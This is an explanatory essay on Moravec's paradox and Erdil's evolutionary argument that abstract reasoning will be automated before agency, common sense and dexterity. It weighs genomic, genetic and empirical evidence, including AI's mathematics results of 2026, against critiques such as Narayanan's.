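# Moravec's Paradox and the Skills AI May Automate Last

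## What Moravec's paradox says and the argument built on it

Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, while the perception and movement people find easy are hard for machines. It is named after Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" at checkers or on intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

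Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had come to much the same view by building a robot. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of the 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky describes how he and Seymour Papert connected a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer to make a machine that could build with children's blocks. The work began in the late 1960s and took several years and hundreds of small programs. Some of the difficulty came from seeing and gripping, and the rest came from things nobody thinks of as knowledge, such as not pulling a block out of the tower to put on top of it. Minsky thought people overlook such difficulties because "we're least aware of what our minds do best". The psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the idea in *The Language Instinct* (1994), writing that thirty-five years of AI research had shown that "the hard problems are easy and the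 easy problems are hard".

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow fields such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but perhaps a hundred thousand to refine abstract thought. Extrapolating from the growth of computing power, he expected robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040, and machines that could replace people in every essential task some time after 2050.

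Several recent writers have used Moravec's paradox to forecast how AI will affect the economy. They expect AI to master abstract reasoning and much knowledge work first, but to stay weak for years at carrying out long projects, everyday judgment and handling objects. Because most jobs need some of these skills, they expect most jobs to stay hard to automate for years too.

### Three claims under one name

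People cite the paradox in support of three different claims, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others.

Moravec's paradox is partly a claim about engineering, that some skills are harder to build than others. Moravec illustrated this with chess. Around 1990, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for picking up the pieces.

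Another is that machines will take over jobs in the same order. Pinker drew this conclusion in 1994, warning stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, and telling gardeners, receptionists and cooks that their jobs were secure for decades. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, likewise expected people to keep doing construction, repair, cleaning and transport after computers had automated most handling of information. But jobs do not match skills that neatly. A receptionist, for example, mostly talks to people and keeps a calendar. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, warns against equating in-person work with work that needs dexterity, because teachers and pharmacists usually work in person but their jobs don't demand much perception or movement, unlike those of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

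Jacob Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, worked the order out for the whole US labor market. "Exposure" here means the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Schaal had language models score some 19,000 tasks from a government database of occupations on four features:

- how much people differ in ability at the task
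- how much training data exists
- how much the task depends on know-how that nobody has written down
- how far the brain's methods outrun those of artificial networks

Management, science and engineering ranked as most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index of whether GPT-4 could halve the time a task takes, which gives the scoring some support. But Schaal took the four features largely from Erdil's essay, so the ranking shows what the paradox implies for jobs, and only what happens to those jobs later can test it.

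The most ambitious claim is that the order in which jobs are automated determines how fast AI transforms the world. But people who agree that programmers go before plumbers can still disagree about whether the world changes in three years or thirty, because that also depends on how long the gap between the two lasts and how much a half-automated economy can do in the meantime. Marc Bara's *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows how much the answer depends on the numbers. In its worked example, output is the product of the square roots of cognitive work and physical work, and an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation to replace as an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows about 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, and in the decades between, workers still earn half of all income.

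The ten-million-fold gap and the growth rate are both assumptions. If computing power doubled every year, the same formula would give roughly 3 and 27 years. People can remain indispensable even while the economy changes very quickly. Between the two dates, output in the example grows about 10% a year, which is about half the rate of computing power and several times faster than the world economy grows now.

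### Late skills, kinds of work and kinds of change

"Late skills" are the three abilities that, according to the argument, AI will master last. **Long-horizon agency** is the ability to pursue a goal over hours, days or weeks, keeping track of progress and recovering from errors without help. People use it when they organize a house move and find another van after the first one cancels. Erdil's favorite example of AI lacking this ability, which he gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025, was Anthropic's model Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude could give a player decent advice on getting out of a cave called Mount Moon, but was stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game itself.

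**Robust common sense** is reliable judgment about everyday objects, people and situations, including what nobody thought to state. A guest who finds the bathroom door locked waits without being told that somebody is inside. In an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and Barnett discuss a test in which a model must find a password in one of a row of numbered files. Opening a file costs a dollar, and the rules state that if a file is empty, every lower-numbered file is empty too. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. The reasoning models of early 2025 opened files at random. The puzzle takes only a few steps, so a poor memory for long tasks cannot explain the failure. For this reason, Erdil counts common sense as a separate skill.

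**Physical manipulation**, or dexterity, means using hands or tools to handle objects that move, bend or resist. Matthew Barnett proposes assembling IKEA furniture as a benchmark. Most adults can do this, but a factory robot that repeats fixed motions cannot.

**Remote work** is work that a person could do entirely through a computer, such as preparing a client's tax return, even if people now do it in an office. **Physical work** requires moving or handling things on the spot, such as mending a leaking pipe. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) uses an estimate that jobs which can be done from home account for 46% of US wages, about $7.4 trillion a year. So even if all remote work were automated, jobs that earn more than half of US wages would remain, though some of them, such as teaching, require people to be present but involve little physical work.

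A **research-led takeoff** is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research, before most of the economy is automated. For example, a company's AI might find a cheaper way to train its successor, and the successor might find a better one a few months later, while supermarket workers still stack shelves by hand. **Diffusion** is the spread of a technology through firms and households after it works. Most people still drive themselves to work more than fifteen years after Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads.

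### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. AI masters abstract reasoning before the late skills.
2. Most remote and physical jobs need the late skills.
3. The late skills arrive slowly.
4. Tasks left to people limit what automated tasks add.
5. AI research needs the late skills, or needs chips, power and buildings that depend on them.

Conclusion: AI transforms the economy through broad, gradual automation and not through a research-led takeoff.

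Premises 1 to 3 concern what AI can do and when. If they hold, most jobs will outlast the arrival of machines that reason better than people. The economy could still change quickly if cheap reasoning were worth so much that the remaining jobs hardly mattered, but premise 4 rules this out. An AI that could do AI research might also work out the late skills in months, so the conclusion does not follow from the first four premises alone. Premise 5 rules out this shortcut by holding that either AI cannot do the research without the late skills or progress cannot continue on roughly the chips that already exist. A critic has to refute both claims.

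The second premise depends on how one pictures a job. Erdil told Patel in April 2025 that AI systems could not yet book a flight properly, that they probably would by the end of the year, and that this would change little. Travel agents do book flights, but they spend most of their time on other things. Patel replied that everything else people do on a computer consists of tasks like booking a flight, and Erdil answered that the difficulty lies in putting those tasks together. Barnett makes the related point that most jobs are continuing processes in which a worker needs to know the history of a project and of the people involved, rather than one-off, self-contained problems.

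Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, makes the fullest case in these conversations that the late skills will arrive slowly. Over the ten years or so before 2025, developers scaled up the computation used in training by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Besiroglu counts about three big new abilities in that time, or one for every three orders of magnitude: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning with mathematics and code. He thinks three or four more orders remain before the cost becomes a sizable fraction of world output, which at the old rate would yield one more ability, perhaps two. But nobody knows how to count abilities. Barnett, looking at the same record, thinks there may be only two or three left and that AI could acquire agency as abruptly as it did language. Erdil replies that new gaps keep appearing once the old ones close, so any short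 list of what is missing will probably turn out to be incomplete.

AI research is a difficult case for this argument. In a 2024 essay, Erdil predicted that the abstract reasoning parts of research, including AI research, would be among the first tasks automated. A few months later, he argued that automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. These claims are compatible only if abstract reasoning is a modest share of a researcher's work, and the rest is interpreting vague instructions, working with huge code bases and choosing which experiments get computing time. The size of that share matters more to the argument than how hard it is to automate manual trades such as plumbing.

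### Who defends the argument and who rejects it

The argument's main defender is Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends. In April 2025, his median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about twenty years, with a 30% chance of this happening within ten. He gave only about a 10% chance to a software-only takeoff, in which research drives rapid progress through better algorithms while the stock of chips hardly grows. He also admitted that his arguments against such a takeoff were not very strong.

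"Gradual" here still allows for explosive economic growth later. Erdil and Besiroglu both expect it eventually, once AI has spread through the economy and the economy can build chips, power plants and factories much faster. But they reject the idea that intelligence alone sets it off. Besiroglu compares the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, when farming, transport, law and finance all had to change along with the engines.

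Erdil's dates deserve some caution. In November 2023 he expected an AI that could do any remote job in about forty years. Roughly a year and a half later, on the podcast with Barnett, he said thirty, and the April 2025 essay gives twenty. He had also been too pessimistic about progress in mathematics and AI companies' revenue growth. The defenders have a commercial interest too. Fortune reported that Besiroglu and Erdil were among those leaving Epoch AI for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

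The best-known opposing view is AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, AI companies build systems as capable as human experts in early 2027, these systems automate AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* directly contradicts premise 5. It starts from an AI that does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and more cheaply, and projects the following steps assuming that training computation does not increase. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since changed their dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimates a 60% or greater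 chance that an AI system can build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He says he reached this view reluctantly.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, agrees with neither camp. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he calls the paradox neither true nor useful, because it reflects which problems AI researchers choose to work on. Yet he too expects slow change, since even a breakthrough needs supporting infrastructure and takes a long time to deploy. Electric power, for example, took 40 years to replace steam in factories. His forecast therefore doesn't depend on the paradox. If a robot learned to assemble furniture next month, that would count against premise 3 but not against his forecast, and a slow spread of AI through the economy would not show that Moravec was right.

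## Why evolution might make easy skills hard to automate

Moravec explained the paradox by arguing that a skill feels easy when evolution has already refined it. Human ancestors who saw or moved badly left fewer offspring, while abstract thought is too recent for selection to have improved it as much. In *Mind Children*, he called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and suspected that it seems difficult only because people have not yet mastered it.

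Moravec illustrates how badly the brain suits arithmetic by imagining a surgeon who rewires one into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. Its owner could calculate a million times faster than the early computers. Real people manage about a digit a second because they do arithmetic with tens of billions of neurons that evolved for vision and movement. On this account, computers overtook people at arithmetic so early because people waste nearly all of their brain's computing capacity when they do it, whereas they waste very little when they see.

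### The retina and the rising flood

Moravec estimated how much hardware that is by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already reproduced its job. According to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second for the whole brain.

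This assumes that the rest of the brain computes as densely as the retina does. An earlier estimate by Moravec was ten times lower because he had scaled up by the number of neurons, as he explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. He also used chess as a check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for the fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

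The same essay compares human abilities to a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memorization are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. Computing power is a flood that slowly covers the land. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

Erdil estimates that a single Nvidia H100 chip has about as much raw processing power as a human brain. If computing power were all machines needed, they should by now be catching up with people at the skills Moravec expected to be automated last, yet they still lag behind at many of them. Erdil's version of the argument tries to explain what else is missing.

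### Erdil's calculation

Erdil begins with the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. He treats each firing of a synapse as roughly one multiplication and addition in an artificial neural network. Synapses fire between 1 and 100 times a second on average, so the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. People have lived for about a billion seconds by age 30, so "training" an adult brain takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

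Other estimates roughly agree, within a wide margin. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared four estimation methods and consulted more than 30 experts. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the work, Carlsmith writes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain. Grace (2015) cites 10¹⁸ for simulating the brain's neurons one spike at a time. That would raise the lifetime total to 10²⁷, but simulating a brain is more demanding than matching what it can do.

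The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* gives the same figure, while Erdil uses 400 megabytes. Storing the strength of 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, over 100,000 times as much. Erdil concludes that evolution cannot have encoded the brain's learned content in the genome and can only have shaped the brain's architecture, its method of learning and some basic instincts. In machine-learning terms, evolution produced the training procedure that runs during each person's life.

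Erdil then compares brains with AI systems on computation, data and algorithms. The largest AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain, and far more data, so where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms. He expects the brain's best algorithms to be for skills that are old, because natural selection is slow, and that made a large difference to survival and reproduction when done well. Seeing, walking and grasping meet both conditions. General reasoning and language are too new, which is why Erdil isn't surprised that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots.

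### Predicting which tasks come first

Nobody can directly measure how strongly evolution selected for a given skill, so Erdil proposes using the variation between people as a proxy. If selection has pushed a skill close to its limit in everyone, people should differ little at it. The wider the gap between typical and best performers after equal training, the earlier AI should automate the task. The proxy also explains why the paradox surprises people, who usually judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else.

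People differ much less in walking ability than in chess ability. An adult walking at an ordinary pace covers the distance of a marathon in about nine hours, and the best runners take about two. Most of that gap comes from comparing trained runners with untrained walkers. In chess, a grandmaster would beat an ordinary player in almost every game, even if the ordinary player had four or five times as long to think. Even among people who have studied chess equally long, some become grandmasters and most never come close. In mathematical research, Erdil thinks genetic differences alone could easily make one person ten times as productive as another. We should therefore expect AI to master chess and mathematics early and walking late.

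Plumbing is a less clear case. Most apprentices become competent, and the best plumber probably doesn't fit pipes ten times as fast as an average one, so by this proxy the manual work should be automated late. But plumbers also diagnose leaks, and their skill at that probably varies more. AI might be able to locate a leak long before a robot can reach behind the boiler to fix it. The proxy therefore works better for tasks than for whole jobs.

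Erdil's list of early tasks has four parts:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering, which also has plentiful training data
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- large parts of senior management, though he expects people to keep the job titles for social and legal reasons

The late jobs are those of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

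Erdil puts management on the early list because running large organizations is a new skill that people are particularly bad at. But it also takes long-horizon agency, which is one of the late skills. Erdil does expect a shortage of training data to slow the automation of management, but that has nothing to do with evolution. The evolutionary account gives good grounds for expecting dexterity to be automated late, but much weaker grounds for expecting the same of agency.

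### What a small genome can hold

The calculation about the genome has support from neuroscience, but the conclusion Erdil draws from it is disputed. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) calls the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck". Identifying which of 100 billion neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

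Yet Zador thinks most animal behavior is innate. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The genome can hold rules for wiring the brain, even though it can't list all the connections, and a short rule can specify a very large network.

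Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether such rules can encode a skill. They alternated between training a network with about 600,000 connections to recognize handwritten digits and fitting a second network, with about 2,000 parameters, to generate the strengths of those connections. A large network built entirely from the small one recognized 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with 98% after ordinary training and 10% by guessing. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also finds that severe compression need not hurt performance in networks with a form of short-term memory.

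So a small genome can hold some learned content, but Shuvaev and colleagues compressed their network only 322-fold, far less than the human genome would need. Their method also did not speed up learning. In a further test on color photographs, the compressed network started out ahead but then improved at the same rate as one that started from scratch. Erdil's account depends on evolution having improved learning itself. Evolution probably both stored content in the genome and improved learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) assumes this when it describes the genome as storing innate expectations and learning mechanisms.

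If the genome passes on some of what earlier generations learned, Erdil's claim that AI systems use more data than brains may not hold for seeing and moving. A newborn animal would start with information from the lives of what Zador calls "countless quadrillions" of ancestors and relatives, which may be more data than any robot has had. Moravec's order would still hold, but robots might need more experience rather than a better way of learning. Humans, however, spend unusually long learning. A child needs about a year to walk and several more to handle tools well, so Erdil's claim may apply better to human tool use than to a colt's walking.

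Recent AI does count against another part of Moravec's account. He thought reasoning works only because much older knowledge of how to see and move supports it. Zador similarly proposed that AI aim first for the intelligence of a mouse, from which human intelligence might be a small step. Language models learned to write and reason mostly from text, without first reaching the intelligence of a mouse.

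### Old skills that machines found easy

Erdil acknowledges that communication fits Moravec's argument poorly. Animals have signaled to each other for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that communication came under little selection until human culture took off, because being good at it is of little use when everyone else is bad at it. This is plausible for complicated messages but less so for courtship displays, where an animal that signals badly may leave no offspring.

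The example also shows that the theory's predictions depend on how a skill is classified. Moravec placed social interaction with locomotion among the hardest skills to automate, while Erdil treats language as new and therefore easy. A chatbot that holds a good conversation contradicts the theory if conversation is an ancient social skill, but confirms it if conversation is a recent linguistic one. The chatbot is a test of the theory only if conversation was classified before the result was known.

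A skill's age also makes it hard to copy only if evolution kept improving the skill. If selection found a simple and nearly perfect solution early, the next hundred million years would have added nothing for engineers to reproduce. Erdil admits this is possible. He thinks otherwise because AI still performs poorly at some of these tasks, but that poor performance is what the theory is supposed to explain. Moravec's favorite example, edge detection in the retina, is evidence against the theory. It is very old and vital to survival, yet a programmer can reproduce each detection in about 100 instructions.

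### Whether selection makes people alike

Athletes are a problem for the proxy, which treats a small gap between performers as a sign that a skill is old. Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players perform feats of perception and movement that most people could not learn with any amount of practice. A defender of the proxy can answer that gymnastics is a recent invention and that people differ much less at walking. But surgery and plumbing are recent too, and they are on the late list only because they draw on an older ability to control the hands. Gymnastics draws on equally old abilities. If people have to decide how old a skill is before they can interpret the gap between performers, the gap is poor evidence of the skill's age.

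Genetic evidence gives little support to the idea that long periods of natural selection make individuals alike. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) points out that traits close to survival and reproduction, such as fertility, typically show more genetic variation relative to their average than body shape does. Biologists had reason to expect the opposite, since natural selection should use up the genetic differences it acts on, and Hill knew of no adequate explanation.

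Support for Erdil's argument depends on how one measures variation. In *Levels of additive genetic variation vary substantially between species*, Zijmers, Abson and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of estimates from animals and plants. Traits close to fitness had the lowest heritability, meaning that genes accounted for the smallest share of the differences between individuals. Low heritability would support Erdil if it meant low variation, but a trait can have low heritability and still vary a great deal, because differences in food or luck are large as well. His proxy is how far the best performers exceed the typical one, which is closer to variation relative to the average. On a genetic measure of that kind, behavior varied more than any other type of trait.

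How much a trait appears to vary also depends on its units. In the same data, traits measured like mass showed 3.5 times as much relative variation as traits measured like length, and there is no natural unit for comparing chess with walking. None of this refutes the proxy for human skills, since fertility reflects everything that can go wrong in an animal's life, while walking is a single ability. But it does mean that the evidence for the proxy is mostly a handful of intuitive examples.

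### Data in place of better algorithms

Even if the brain has much better algorithms for old skills, engineers may not need to match them. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, expects the first human-level AI systems to run on worse algorithms than the brain's and to make up for it with more computation. In his view, AI reaches human level first on tasks where it has a large advantage in data and only a small disadvantage in algorithms. Language is such a task because people have written so much down, while plumbing has no comparable record of what a plumber's hands feel and do.

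The same essay shows how little the argument helps to predict dates. Erdil estimates that evolution could have used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find the brain's learning algorithm. He guesses that AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total by early 2025, and that this total would grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to be any order of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, covering three more of those fifteen orders gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% because the model might be wrong, then adds that the true figure should be significantly higher, though he can't say by how much, because developers can substitute computation and data for better algorithms.

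As Moravec noted in 1998, every animal must learn for itself, but engineers can train one robot and copy the result to all the others. Robots can also pool their experience. In less than twelve days, a thousand robots working around the clock would log a billion seconds, about what a person lives through by 30. A robot probably learns much less from each second than a child does, so the fleet might have to be far larger or run for years, but the evolutionary argument doesn't limit the fleet's size.

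## How well the paradox fits the record, and other explanations of the order

If large amounts of data can make up for worse algorithms, the order in which AI acquires its abilities may have little to do with evolution. The argument's first premise, that AI masters abstract reasoning before the late skills, has broadly held so far. AI now proves famous theorems, but no robot works as a plumber. However, the evolutionary explanation also implies an order in which AI should have acquired the abilities it already has, and that order fits the record much less well.

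### The order so far

| Date | Ability | What happened | Rough age of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue beat the world champion | 1,500 years |
| 2012–2013 | Recognizing objects in images | Deep learning made programs far more accurate | Hundreds of millions of years |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players | Over 2,000 years |
| 2022 | Fluent language | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Probably over 100,000 years |
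| 2025 | Programming | Coding agents began to take over much of the writing of code | Under 100 years |
| 2026 | Research mathematics | AI solved dozens of well-known open problems | Over 2,000 years |

If evolutionary age determined the order, object recognition would have come last on this list, but it came second. Narayanan points out in AI as Normal Technology that researchers cited computer vision as a standard example of Moravec's paradox until the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013. Most of the scientific ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*. It happened once researchers ran those ideas on graphics chips (GPUs). The need for GPUs partly vindicates Moravec, who had always said that computer vision needed more computing power. But he also listed theorem proving among the skills that computers had reached by 1998, and they didn't prove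 theorems at research level until 2026.

A defender of the paradox can object that the table mixes standards. Deep Blue had to beat the best player alive and the models of 2026 had to prove results nobody had proved before, whereas image recognition only had to approach ordinary eyesight. Moravec compared computers with an ordinary adult, and they already played checkers at that level in the 1980s. By that standard, mathematics would appear several years earlier in the table. The objection is fair, but it weakens the premise, because scientists and engineers need to reason much better than an average adult, and AI reached that level well after it learned to label photographs.

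### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows how quickly AI can gain an ability once progress begins. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The result shocked mathematicians, but Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so success at them would not necessarily carry over to research.

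In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem open since 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A week later, human researchers adapted the proof's main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the community around Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, has verified the proof.

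djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the change by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 300, 95 fell in 2026. People working alone solved seven of these, and AI systems, or people working with them, solved the other 88, according to the figures that Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes.

This is the best evidence for the first premise, but it also shows that the premise is little help in predicting when a skill will be automated. In 1991, Moravec rated machines about equal to people at theorem proving, but mathematicians had little reason to agree for the next three decades.

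### What a rival forecast got right

The paradox looks better when compared with a well-known forecast that used different reasoning. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated how susceptible 702 occupations were to computerization and concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk. They expected machines to struggle with three kinds of task: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. In a sketch from Osborne's slides, manual skill protects surgeons, originality protects fashion designers and biologists, and social skill protects event planners, while telemarketers, court clerks and dishwashers have little protection.

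*The Future of Employment* was right that manipulation would be hard to automate. It was also right about programming, where it expected algorithms to learn from large databases of code and eventually write better programs than people do. But creativity turned out to be weak protection against automation, since AI now produces images, prose and original proofs. Frey and Osborne also expected robots to gradually take over a wide range of low-wage service jobs, but restaurants still employ people to wash dishes. Moravec's paradox would have given better predictions about both creative work and service jobs.

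Erdil blames the forecast's failures on extrapolation from the software of the day. He quotes a passage in which Frey and Osborne say automation depends on programmers being able to write rules for every contingency, a limit that deep learning removed. As another example, he reproduces a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which does not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics.

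Erdil is a little unfair to Frey and Osborne. Elsewhere in the same paper, they argue that machines can already do almost any task for which enough data exists, apart from the three bottlenecks. In the passage Erdil quotes, they add that computers do best where success is measurable and easy to evaluate, which fits the mathematics of 2026 rather well.

### How selection can create a paradox

Narayanan doubts there is any pattern to explain. To test the paradox, he says, one would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the results. Nobody has done this. The examples supporting the paradox come from tasks that AI researchers find interesting, which are a peculiar sample.

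Tasks can be divided into four groups by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Some are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. Programmers solve thousands of these, and nobody remarks on it. Others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices and reading undeciphered ancient scripts. Serious researchers mostly avoid these because they see no way to make progress.

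Playing soccer, in the top left corner, is easy for people and hard for AI. Researchers like such tasks because people's ability to do them shows that they are possible. Searching the web, in the bottom right corner, is hard for people and easy for AI, and companies invest in it because it is useful.

Suppose each corner holds 100 tasks. Then you can't predict how hard a task is for AI from how hard it is for people. If you remove the tasks in the bottom left and top right, every remaining task is easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse. The correlation drops from zero to minus one, although nothing about people or AI has changed.

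OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is rare evidence about the top right corner because it includes a count of failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. Of those results, 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The other 3,600 or so problems remain hard for both people and AI, and few people will ever cite them as evidence about the paradox.

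The objection shows that a task's difficulty for people is not, by itself, a guide to its difficulty for AI, so the paradox fails as a general law. But selection cannot explain why some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI. Roboticists have worked on grasping since Minsky's block-building machine of the 1960s, so neglect is not the reason AI is worse at grasping than at chess. The argument about automation does not need the general law, only the narrower claim that three particular skills are hard for AI and that most jobs use them. That claim has to be established separately for each skill.

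### Is open-ended reasoning still unsolved?

Narayanan also rejects the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. In his view, machines reason well only in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete. He argues that open-ended reasoning needs common sense, and in January 2026 he considered the problem of getting AI to replace human experts in fields such as law or scientific research "still very much unsolved". He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

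For mathematical research, this view did not last the year. A proof either follows the rules or doesn't, so one could call mathematics a closed domain too, but the number of possible steps is unlimited, and finding a proof often means noticing that an idea from one field applies in another. According to Leech and colleagues, only 21% of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly doing something other than searching for a case that breaks a rule. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favorite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another borrowed from ergodic theory. The model used it in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart.

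Outside mathematics and programming, Narayanan's view has held up better. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, observes that lawyers, architects, salespeople and professors all use AI, but it does not seem close to transforming their work. Narayanan offers a reason that fits both this record and the one in mathematics and programming. An AI can play millions of chess games and learn at once who won, but it cannot write millions of legal arguments and get quick, accurate feedback on which are good. If that is the obstacle, what matters is whether a machine can check the reasoning, and a closed domain is just one place where checking is easy.

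### A test that contains its own answer

Schaal's exposure index of October 2025 looks like the systematic test Narayanan asks for, since it includes dull tasks as well as interesting ones. Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored each task from 0 to 2 on the four factors. Schaal averaged the factors with equal weight and counted an occupation's core tasks twice. Management ranked near the top and construction near the bottom. Among individual occupations, online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers were near the top, and riggers, power-line installers and quarry workers who split rock were at the bottom.

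The OpenAI and Anthropic models' scores were closely correlated (0.81). The scores from Google's smaller model matched theirs less closely and covered only about 60% of the tasks. That model also tended to rate any job with "technician" in its name as highly exposed, which probably explains why pharmacy technicians also appear among the five most exposed occupations.

Schaal's instructions to the raters described each factor in the theory and illustrated each score with an example. Debugging software was the example of a task with plentiful data. Schaal reports that the ranking matches Erdil's list of early tasks, but a model that applies Erdil's criteria faithfully will reproduce that list even if the criteria have nothing to do with what AI can do. Schaal acknowledges that the examples may have influenced the scores, though he notes that software jobs are not in the top five.

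The correlation of 0.72 with the earlier index, by Eloundou and colleagues, does not remove the circularity, since that index also consists of judgments about tasks by GPT-4 and people. Schaal mentions one link to behavior, a study in which use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot correlated at more than 0.7 with the earlier index. This doesn't show that Schaal's scores correlate strongly with use, because two measures that correlate with a third at 0.72 and 0.70 can correlate with each other at anything from about 0.01 to almost 1. Finding out would require comparing Schaal's scores with use directly.

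Even a good match would not show that evolution is the reason. Only one of the four factors, how much people differ in ability, is Erdil's proxy for how long evolution has worked on a skill. Two others, data and unwritten know-how, are rival explanations, and averaging all four makes it impossible to tell which one accounts for the match. None of the four measures how long a task takes, which may be why management ranks so high.

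### Data and unwritten knowledge

The data explanation is that AI first learns the skills that people have recorded most. It accounts for language and programming, where the internet supplied enormous numbers of examples, and for vision, where the breakthrough system of 2012 learned from more than a million labeled photographs. Frey and Osborne had noticed the same thing in translation, where Google could train and test its software on United Nations documents that human experts had translated into six languages.

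Go is harder to explain by the availability of human records. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, became better than any human player by playing millions of games against itself, without learning from human games. A lack of records hardly matters when a machine can produce its own experience.

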